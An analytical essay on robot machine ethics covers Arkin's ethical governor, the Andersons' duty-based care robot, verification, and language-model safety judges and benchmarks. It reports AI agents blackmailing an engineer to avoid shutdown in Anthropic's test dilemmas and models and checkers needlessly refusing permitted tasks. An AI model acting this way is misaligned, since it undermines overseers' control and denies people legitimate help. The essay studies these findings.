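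In two cases, the scenarios show that the rules produce the decisions their designers intended, but they do not test whether a drone could recognise a funeral or tell a convoy of soldiers from a convoy of refugees. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assume accurate identification of targets and provide the necessary information from the start. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects that robots will eventually behave better than soldiers, but he calls the work "very preliminary". The unsolved problems he lists include distinguishing combatants from civilians and putting international law into a form that a machine can use.

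### The responsibility advisor and the override

Before a mission, the operator has to go through another program, the responsibility advisor. It first checks the operator's identity, authorisation and date of training. The operator then selects a mission that a commander has approved and accepts its obligations one at a time. For each one, the advisor shows related cases from the news and the relevant laws of war. Next, the operator accepts any prohibitions that have changed since the training and types their name to take responsibility for the mission. The advisor then passes the rules to the governor.

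To test the advisor, Arkin and colleagues had an experimenter play an inexperienced user in two missions. One was the funeral, and the other was based on a video in which a helicopter pilot wounds a man and is then told to kill him. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. The test did not examine whether real operators would read them or break the law less often, which the group planned to study later. Even an operator who understood every rule would face the ICRC's problem of not knowing what the weapon will encounter.

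During the mission, the governor sets a variable, "permission to fire", to true or false. An operator's override reverses its value.

| Governor's verdict | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No override | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Override | The weapon cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack quickly from the console, without first reading an explanation. Forcing an attack through is deliberately slow. The operator sees every prohibition the attack would violate, with the reasons and any expert opinion on similar cases, and must tick off each prohibition. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must enter a separate code. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

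Arkin and colleagues take the justification for such an override from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allowed breaches of the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe. They treat a robot under override as an extension of the soldier, who takes full responsibility for what it does. But they suggest it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system can only err by not firing. This seems right for a weapon whose main supposed advantage is that it obeys the law. Someone who can meet the conditions for an override probably also has time to use a different weapon.

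An override that reverses the governor's verdict also has a technical problem. Suppose an operator stops an attack, and a second later the governor detects a child and changes its verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still active, it reverses that verdict too, and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software checked it again each time the verdict changed. A separate command that always stops the weapon from firing would be safer.

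### A principle learned from ethicists

A governor that only vetoes actions cannot make a robot help anyone. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, object that acting ethically also means bringing about good outcomes, so their robot ranks its possible actions and picks the best. It ranks them by prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless another duty outweighs it in the particular case.

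For each of the medicine-reminder robot's three main duties, an action gets a positive score if it satisfies the duty and a negative score if it violates it. Scores range from −1 to +1 for preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and from −2 to +2 for providing benefit. To compare two actions, the robot subtracts one action's scores from the other's.

Suppose a patient refuses a medicine, and skipping it would cause harm. Notifying the overseer scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy. Notifying therefore scores 2 points higher on harm and 2 points lower on autonomy. Adding the scores would give a tie, so the robot needs a principle for deciding which duty matters more.

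The Andersons' learning program, GenEth, derived one from an ethicist's judgements. It ranks notifying above not notifying if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences:

- harm is at least 1
- benefit is at least 3
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1

The table applies the principle to the harmful refusal and three invented variations. All figures are differences between notifying and not notifying.

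| Refused medicine | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping it would cause harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Skipping it would lose a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| Skipping it would lose a large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |
| Nothing is at stake, and the patient does not mind | 0 | 0 | 0 | Notify |

The scores change as time passes. Suppose the physician says that skipping the dose does its full harm after eight hours, and that the harm builds up evenly. After t hours, notifying scores t/8 for harm and not notifying scores −t/8, a difference of t/4. The difference reaches 1 after four hours, and the robot e-mails the overseer. If the harm took sixteen hours to develop, the robot would wait eight hours. It would never e-mail about a vitamin that offers only a small benefit and is harmless to skip.

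The robot decides on reminders in the same way. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imagined day in a care home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this because little is at stake yet. Later, when he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, the robot reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem to him and then goes to find a nurse.

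The last row of the table looks odd, since there is no reason to bother a nurse when nothing is at stake. It arises because the program begins with the broadest possible principle and narrows it only as far as the example cases require. The third condition would favour notifying even when that was worse by one degree for harm, three for benefit and one for autonomy, presumably because no example case ruled this out. Such a combination may never occur in practice, but the Andersons are right to call the robot's verdicts on new cases "provisional".

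There is some evidence that a learned principle can generalise. The scoring in the Andersons' earlier advice program allowed for only 18 cases of the dilemma. After learning from four, the program gave the accepted answer in the other 14. This is encouraging, but the Andersons assumed that ethicists agreed on the answers, and such a small set of cases offers little chance of an unexpected result.

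For later principles, Anderson and Anderson used an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This measures agreement with ethicists, so it is only as good as their judgement, and it does not check whether the robot's scores describe the patient correctly. A stronger point in the method's favour is that the robot can explain its choice by identifying the condition that decided it, and people can trace that condition back to the cases it was based on.

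However, the principles get complicated quickly. Dennis and Fisher describe a later version in which the robot also has to keep its battery charged and watch for residents who have stopped moving. It chooses among six actions, using a principle that divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions and that few nurses could check by reading it.

### Proving that the rules work

Formal verification is more reliable than ordinary testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought of trying. It can be done with a model checker, a program that examines every state another program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds.

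When Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine for verification, they replaced its weighted sum with an order of priority. The rebuilt engine labels each predicted outcome, for example as a human in the hole or a robot in a collision, and gives each label a severity. It first keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for humans, and then, among these, the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The weighted sum allowed enough progress towards the goal to make up for some danger to a person, which the order of priority rules out.

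However, the order is so rigid that the robot would have to let itself be destroyed to avoid coming slightly too close to someone, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. The engine also still adds up severity across people. With Winfield's scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a bump, bumping into three people counts as worse than letting one person fall to their death.

The team first ran the engine in the small grid world, with one robot and two people. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that person, the person does not fall into the hole.

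Then they tested the engine without an environment. The model checker assigned every possible combination of four bad outcomes to four abstract actions, giving 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole, every alternative would have done so too. If it selected an action that put the robot in the hole, every alternative either did the same or was bad for a human.

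No number of test runs could provide these guarantees. But in the same grid world, one of the two people fell into the hole 71.9% of the time. The robot could not tell that anyone was in danger until they had started to move, and by then its first move had taken it to the far corner, with the hole in between. The proofs still held, because they guaranteed a rescue only if there was a safe path. The proof for rescuing either person also depended on the layout, which happened never to give the robot a safe path to both at once. If it had, the robot would have had to leave one of them at risk.

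The proofs are about what the robot believes. If its camera misses a person, the robot has no belief that the person is in danger, and the theorem does not apply. ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher describe, has a similar limit. Its makers proved that it selects a plan that violates an ethical principle only when all the other plans are worse, but the proof assumes that another program correctly labels each plan with the principles it would violate.

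Dennis and Fisher propose to build this division into the robot. Separate modules would gather evidence about safety, privacy or autonomy, and an "ethical arbiter" would apply the rules to it. Engineers could then verify the arbiter even if they could not verify the modules. This is a sensible design, as long as people remember that verifying the arbiter does not verify the whole robot. A care robot that misunderstands one refusal in fifty will still do so even if its rules are perfect. Dennis and Fisher consider how robots gather such evidence particularly under-explored, and they found that existing case studies either kept this step very simple or supplied the answers.

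### Settling conflicts in advance

A proof also cannot show that the rules are the right ones. This matters most when two rules conflict, as respect for autonomy and prevention of harm do when a patient refuses a medicine. One approach is for people to settle such conflicts in advance, in rules that cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to a care robot in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. In their view, the robot only carries out a moral choice that people have already made.

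The rules have the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part, called a defeater, states when the rule gives way to another. Doctors, carers, patients and others affected discuss which norm should come first in which circumstances. They should do this as if they did not know which position they would occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might be the patient has a reason to take the patient's refusal seriously.

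In the example, the decision depends on whether the medicine is critical to the patient's health and how urgent it is. Townsend and colleagues write the rules in English and then translate them into a formal language for the robot.

| Refused medicine | English rule | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Do so within one minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Do so within one minute |
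| Critical, low urgency | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Do so within two hours |
| Not critical | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

The English and formal versions of the rules do not match. For a critical medicine of medium urgency, the English rule gives the patient two hours to reconsider, but the formal rule gives one minute. For low urgency, the formal rule sets a deadline of two hours and allows the robot to act straight away, whereas the English rule requires it to wait. These are small errors in an illustration, but verification would miss errors like these if it checked the robot only against the formal version. A nurse who had helped to write the English rules would then be wrong about how the robot behaves.

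The content of the rules is more troubling. The Andersons' robot can only remind the patient or tell someone, but this one has a rule to give a critical medicine to a patient who has refused it. It is unclear how the robot would do so, and the rule applies whether or not the patient is competent to refuse. A competent adult may normally refuse even a medicine they badly need, so "unless the patient is competent and understands the risk" is an obvious defeater to add.

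Townsend and colleagues accept that their method gives people a way to add defeaters but cannot ensure that they find every one. They note that the ranking of norms depends on context, since a trivial harm should not outweigh a serious violation of autonomy. They settled the conflicts in this example themselves and left interviews with the people affected to future work. A group that included patients might have noticed the missing defeater.

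Settling conflicts between duties in advance, rather than leaving the robot to weigh them itself, lets everyone see the choice and argue about it before it affects a patient. For example, ten refusals may be too many or too few to trigger a call, but a family can understand that number and ask for a different one, which is harder with 13 regions of duty scores.

### Can ethics be written down?

All these systems rely on the assumption that people can put the relevant part of ethics into rules, which many philosophers and engineers doubt. Borenstein gives several reasons, writing with Alan Wagner and with Arkin, who had himself spent years working on the governor. People disagree about what is right even within one culture. Strict and lenient parents, for instance, would want a robot to treat their children differently. Values also change over time, and applying a rule rigidly ignores differences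 between individuals. They conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws or codes may be justifiable, but that robots that try to reason morally like humans are not ready for deployment.

The Andersons reply that a robot with a narrow task needs only a small part of ethics. People can agree, without resolving the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians, that a robot should report a missed dose if the patient is about to come to serious harm. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. This is plausible, because a daughter may feel torn between her mother's wishes and her own worries, but most people would not think a robot should have worries of its own to weigh.

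The reply deals well with disagreement, especially since the Andersons would keep machines from deciding where ethicists disagree. It deals less well with unforeseen exceptions to rules, because a narrow task limits what the robot can do but not the reasons a person may have for refusing. The laws of war present the same difficulty. States have written them down in detail, but deciding whether a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians still takes judgement, and Arkin's group had to replace that judgement with a table of five grades.

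The harm a missing exception can do depends on what the rule makes the robot do. Suppose a patient with diabetes refuses her insulin because a hospital has told her to fast before an operation and skip the dose. Neither the three duties nor the SLEEC rules cover this case. The Andersons' robot would eventually send an e-mail, and a nurse would explain that the patient was right. If the SLEEC rules classed the insulin as critical and urgent, the robot following them would have to give it to her within one minute, which could dangerously lower her blood sugar because she is fasting.

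## Language models as the robot's ethical judge

A language model might handle the fasting patient better than either set of rules because it can take her explanation into account. If she says the hospital told her to skip her insulin, the robot can pass her words to the model, even if nobody has written a rule about operations. Language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn from large amounts of text, and vision-language models also accept images. Roboticists already use these models to plan a robot's actions, and the same models can judge whether a plan is acceptable.

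### From a camera image to a verdict

In a typical design, the robot's software sends the language model an instruction, a camera image and a short description of the situation. The prompt can also begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The model reasons in words and outputs a verdict on whether the instruction breaks the rules. If the instruction passes, the software turns it into movements. Otherwise, the robot refuses or does something safer.

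*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the instruction broke the constitution because it risked a fire, cited the rule about hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

A language model can judge far more situations than coded rules can. Arkin's governor could protect a cemetery only if another program had already labelled it a cultural landmark, whereas a vision-language model can recognise a cemetery from the image. However, the model's behaviour is harder to guarantee. Dennis and colleagues could run their engine through all 65,536 combinations of outcomes, but nobody can list every image and sentence that a care robot will encounter. Engineers also cannot be sure how the model will interpret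 a rule. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile.

### Building the ASIMOV benchmark

To measure how good such verdicts are, Sermanet and colleagues built ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. They could not stage dangerous scenes with real people, so they generated most of them from ordinary pictures taken by robots and by people wearing head cameras. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. The context can reverse the answer. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is sensible for a demolition robot,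 but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

Another part of the benchmark comes from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned these into scenarios, such as one with an instruction to slice carrots on a mandoline and forget the guard. A third part consists of ethical dilemmas, many from science fiction.

The collection contains nearly three million instructions, almost all of them for training. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels for it. The "alignment rate" is the share of questions on which the model's verdict matches the human one.

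Gemini generated most of the questions and most of the rules, and it was also the model being tested, so a blind spot in Gemini could affect the questions, the rules and the results. The generated image questions are also a weak test of vision, because a model can often answer them from the text alone, so the team wrote 159 more instructions by hand, such as "Place finger under this", which nobody can judge without seeing the picture.

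### Writing and amending a constitution

For each dangerous scene, the model also wrote a rule that would prevent the bad outcome, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program then assembled a constitution by going through the rules and adding each one only if it was new and did not conflict with the others.

Sermanet and colleagues then had a language model amend the rules. It generated a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, rewrote the rule to cover that situation, and repeated the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating to save a life. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead.

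The team compared 339 constitutions in two modes, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the adversary mode, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey the constitution. They did this to show how much guidance comes from the constitution rather than the model.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
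| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best result, 84.3%, is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the constitution that achieved it scored only four points higher than no constitution, and the two-line constitution did slightly better. The long constitutions mainly helped when the model was acting out bad values, but a model that does this while following an order to obey the constitution is a poor stand-in for one that really has bad values. Amending a constitution did not always help, since ten rounds made Asimov's laws less accurate in both modes.

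Even with the winning constitution, about one verdict in eight was wrong in normal mode. A robot in an ordinary kitchen should make fewer errors, because most of its instructions are harmless, whereas the team deliberately made its scenes risky.

Sermanet and colleagues favour constitutions partly because people can read and edit them, and they want humans to have the final say. That is a good argument for 32 rules but a poor one for the winning constitution, which is about as long as a short novel. Even a readable constitution leaves the model a lot to decide. One the team generated tells the robot always to put people's safety and well-being first and to obtain consent before acting. When a patient refuses a medicine, the model has to settle the conflict between these rules itself, whereas Townsend and colleagues wanted people to settle such conflicts in advance.

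In the same demonstration, the model objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider this a moral judgement on which people differ, and would let the community that uses the robot handle such cases through amendments. Such disagreement need not rule out machine judges. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports the argument that people disagree about human decisions too, so a machine should be judged by the consequences of its decisions.

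### Recognising danger and acting on it

A robot also has to notice a danger as it develops and respond usefully. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at judging whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate.

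The models also had trouble with the robot's physical limits. In one test, the prompt gave a limit, for example that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the limit. Smaller models generally scored lower than large ones, which is a problem because a robot that must react quickly often needs a small model on board.

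The best models have improved since then. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 generated cases. In each case, the model had to choose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking for missing information, taking precautions or handing over to a human. An answer counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, was fully correct in 40.8% of cases with single images and 37.0% with sequences of images. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the newer models, was fully correct in 56.1% and 61.5%, respectively.

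Claude Opus 5.5 never approved a goal that the experts had marked as harmful. On single images, it chose the right response in 72.6% of cases. It usually recognized the danger, but most of its mistakes were inadequate next steps or excessive caution. When the right response was to go ahead, it did something else 49.2% of the time.

Training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, and it stopped accepting harmful goals in the sequences. But it was needlessly cautious in 71.9% of the sequences where it should have gone ahead, up from 10.5%. A robot like that would keep interrupting its supervisor unnecessarily, and the supervisor might stop paying attention.

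Completing tasks well doesn't show that a robot is safe either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot control programs with a success rate above 90% on tabletop tasks acted unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which also covers agents without a body, the best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks without breaking a safety constraint.

### A second model as a check

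Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction from the robot's main model before it reached the robot's body, much as Arkin's governor stood between the planner and the weapon. They did not build the whole system. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built something similar for robot arms that language models control directly.

The system runs safety checks at three points. A "task gate" checks the instruction before planning starts, an "action gate" checks each proposed action, and a "commit gate" applies when the robot opens its gripper or pours something. At each gate, a fast decision model uses the current camera images to produce a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold. The gates and the planning model share a written safety policy.

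Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and on 13 tasks with a real arm, each run once. They counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

| Planning model | Harm in simulation, alone | Harm in simulation, with LEASH | Harmful real runs, alone | Harmful real runs, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
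| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models would surely have called both actions risky if asked. They planned badly because nobody had told them to look for such hazards.

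The simulation results are strong evidence that the system helps. The real runs are too few to show that it makes a robot safe, since a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5% chance of completing thirteen runs without harm. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe goals, and the planning model, which had now been given the safety policy, refused the rest.

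With LEASH, the four models that caused no harm on the real arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. The other two were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife, which the models often declined or never started. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Refusing to pass a knife is an understandable mistake, but a care robot cannot do its job if it freezes whenever someone is within reach.

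Speed also matters for a checker. When Zhu and colleagues tried a general-purpose language model at the gates, each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more checks. The decision model added only about four seconds to a four-minute task. A checker separate from the planner is also worth having because people can manipulate language-model robots through instructions or camera images.

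Developers have begun to test this supervising role themselves. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation, two of the fields where an ethical judge would be most useful.

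*ARC* (2026) cautions that a good result on ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. This caution seems right. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, also concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised settings. A hospital, for example, would have to test the robot on its own wards, with its own medicines and patients.

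### The same task with a different person

A language model's wide knowledge includes people's prejudices. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot would treat people differently because of who they are. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025.

They wrote 16 prompts for tasks such as choosing how close to stand to someone, how far to trust a co-worker, whom to rescue first and whom to ask to serve coffee. Into each prompt they inserted descriptions of gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, even where these had nothing to do with the task. They then calculated how likely the model was to complete the sentence with each available option. In a method that some robots already use, the robot chooses

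option = argmax p(option | prompt)

which is the option to which the model gives the highest probability. One prompt ended with the distance at which the robot would stand from "a German person", and the options were close, moderate and far. If changing only the nationality changes the answer, the robot is discriminating.

The models discriminated, for example by labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. A coded rule about distance can make this mistake only if someone gives it nationality as an input, but a language model can make it whenever that information gets into the prompt, whether a designer includes it or the person mentions it in conversation.

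Azeem and colleagues also gave the models instructions in free language, and every model failed by accepting dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid and to commit sexual predation. The best models now do much better on this kind of test, as Cui and colleagues' results show, but some models made specially for robots do not. The seven-billion-parameter version of RoboBrain 2.0 approved 83.5% of the harmful goals in the image sequences. We have less reason to think that the discrimination has gone away, because the 2026 benchmarks concentrate on physical hazards and on unclear or harmful instructions, so a robot could pass all of them and still keep its distance from disabled residents.

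### The same case in different words

A model can agree with people on most cases without having stable reasons for its verdicts. Its verdict should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording changes. ASIMOV partly tests whether verdicts change with the facts. For some of its scenarios, a model added facts that should reverse the answer. For example, mowing across a steep slope is more acceptable if the mower has roll-over protection and good grip.

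Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human verdict 83.6% of the time when Sermanet and colleagues asked whether an instruction was undesirable, but 76.1% of the time when they asked whether it broke a one-line constitution called "You Decide". The scenes were the same and the constitution left the judgement to the model in both cases, so some verdicts must have depended on the wording of the question.

Word order may also affect a model's answer. In tasks where the robot chose between two people, Azeem and colleagues expected that a model might favour whoever came first in the sentence, so they asked each question in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Averaging is a fair way to measure prejudice, but it hides the effect of order, which could influence the choice of a robot in a hotel lobby because it would normally ask the question only once.

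A better measure would put each case in several wordings and count it as correct only if the model gets every version right. Suppose a model scores 90% with each of three wordings. If it always fails on the same cases, it gets all three versions right in 90% of cases. If its mistakes are independent, that falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The ordinary score is 90% either way. The difference matters for a care robot because residents will word a refusal differently, such as "I don't want it" or "not today, dear".

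### Whether trained values carry over

When a constitution does not cover a case, the model relies on the values it acquired in training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied how well such values carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

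They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical problem and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations cut the rate to about 1% with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, which training on test-like dilemmas had not done.

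Values can carry over, especially if the training explains them, but the study also describes a case where they did not. Anthropic had trained its earlier models to behave well almost entirely in conversations, and this was not enough once the models began to use software tools by themselves. Moving from software tools to a physical body is a similar step. None of the experiments involved a robot, and the low scores of the 2025 models on video and on physical limits suggest that good judgement in text does not automatically extend to physical action. In the ROBOSHACKLES test, most robot control models acted on harmful instructions every time, whereas the best planning models now refuse nearly all of them. A robot may use both kinds of model, and the planner's refusal protects people only if the controller never receives the instruction by another route.

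Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then relies on fictional portrayals of AIs in its training data. A care home that renames its robot "Rosie" should therefore repeat its safety tests, even though it would not expect a new name to change the robot's ethics.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

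If Arkin's governor reports that a rule blocked an attack, the report is accurate because it comes from the same calculation as the decision. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what produced the verdict.

The explanations are still useful. The one about the fragile banana revealed the mistake at once, and a nurse could have corrected it. Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the right danger in about 96% of the single-image cases where it chose the right response. Its explanations are therefore good guides to the hazard, but a model could reach a verdict for one reason and then report a better one.

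One way to test a robot's explanation is to change the stated reason and keep everything else the same. For example, a robot might keep its distance from a visitor and explain that the corridor is narrow. If it stands just as far away in a wide hall, but comes closer when the prompt gives the visitor another nationality, the explanation was false. The method of Azeem and colleagues covers the second part of this test, changing the visitor's nationality. The test requires many runs with small changes, so developers can do it before they sell a robot, but a nurse cannot do it during a medicine round.

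Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that a model's professed principles are connected to its behaviour. Among their experimental models, those that better remembered Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act, tended to blackmail less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. It is unclear which answer better predicts what a robot would do.

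The fast checkers in LEASH produce no explanations, so they avoid the problem of false ones. If a checker wrongly let a robot pour hot water near a child, an investigator would have the camera images, the proposed action and a score above the threshold, but no rule to correct.

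## What human supervisors catch and what they miss

Most of the robots described so far leave some decisions to a person. The Andersons' robot e-mails an overseer, an operator can override Arkin's governor, and in some of Cui and colleagues' test cases the right response was to hand over to a human. These designs assume that the person will catch the robot's mistakes. To do that, the person has to notice the mistake, understand the situation, judge what should happen, and intervene in time.

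A failure at any of these steps lets the error through. If a nurse manages each step nine times out of ten, and her failures are independent, she succeeds at all four in only about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Good ethical judgement helps only with the third step, so it can't help the patient if the nurse never opens the robot's e-mail.

### What people can add

People often know things that the robot does not. A nurse may have heard from a colleague that the patient refusing her insulin is due for an operation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Army's Patriot air-defence system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he argues that algorithms handle ambiguous situations badly, so the operators have to resolve them, if they have the time and expertise.

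That proviso matters most in situations nobody foresaw, where people are supposed to have their greatest advantage. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blames training built on rote drills, which makes operators as brittle as the software. People probably recognise unforeseen cases better than fixed rules can, but only if they have practised on difficult ones.

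Mercy is harder to measure because experiments on supervision typically score people on identifying something correctly, and mercy often means holding back after a correct identification. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the rules allow him to shoot, but Arkin's governor lacks that discretion. The decision not to bomb the Taliban funeral looks like mercy, but Arkin's simulated drone made the same decision by following a single coded rule.

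A person can also answer for a decision. An inquiry can question a supervisor even if they missed the error, although the blame may then fall on an operator who had little real control. Accountability is therefore a reason to have a supervisor even where supervision doesn't improve accuracy.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

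Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in what looked like a fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher first led each volunteer to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly, sometimes entering the wrong room and going round in circles, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although the volunteers had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot.

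The exit at the back might have been a good one, so following the robot there was not clearly a mistake. More worryingly, when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit in a follow-up test, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. But the study had only 42 volunteers, most of them students. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers suggested some volunteers may have sensed no real danger or followed the robot out of politeness. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so urgency may explain part of the result.

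Identifying aircraft is closer to what a military supervisor does. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

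People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it, but a lot seems to make them less willing. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These figures measure reliance on AI more than bias, because changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right.

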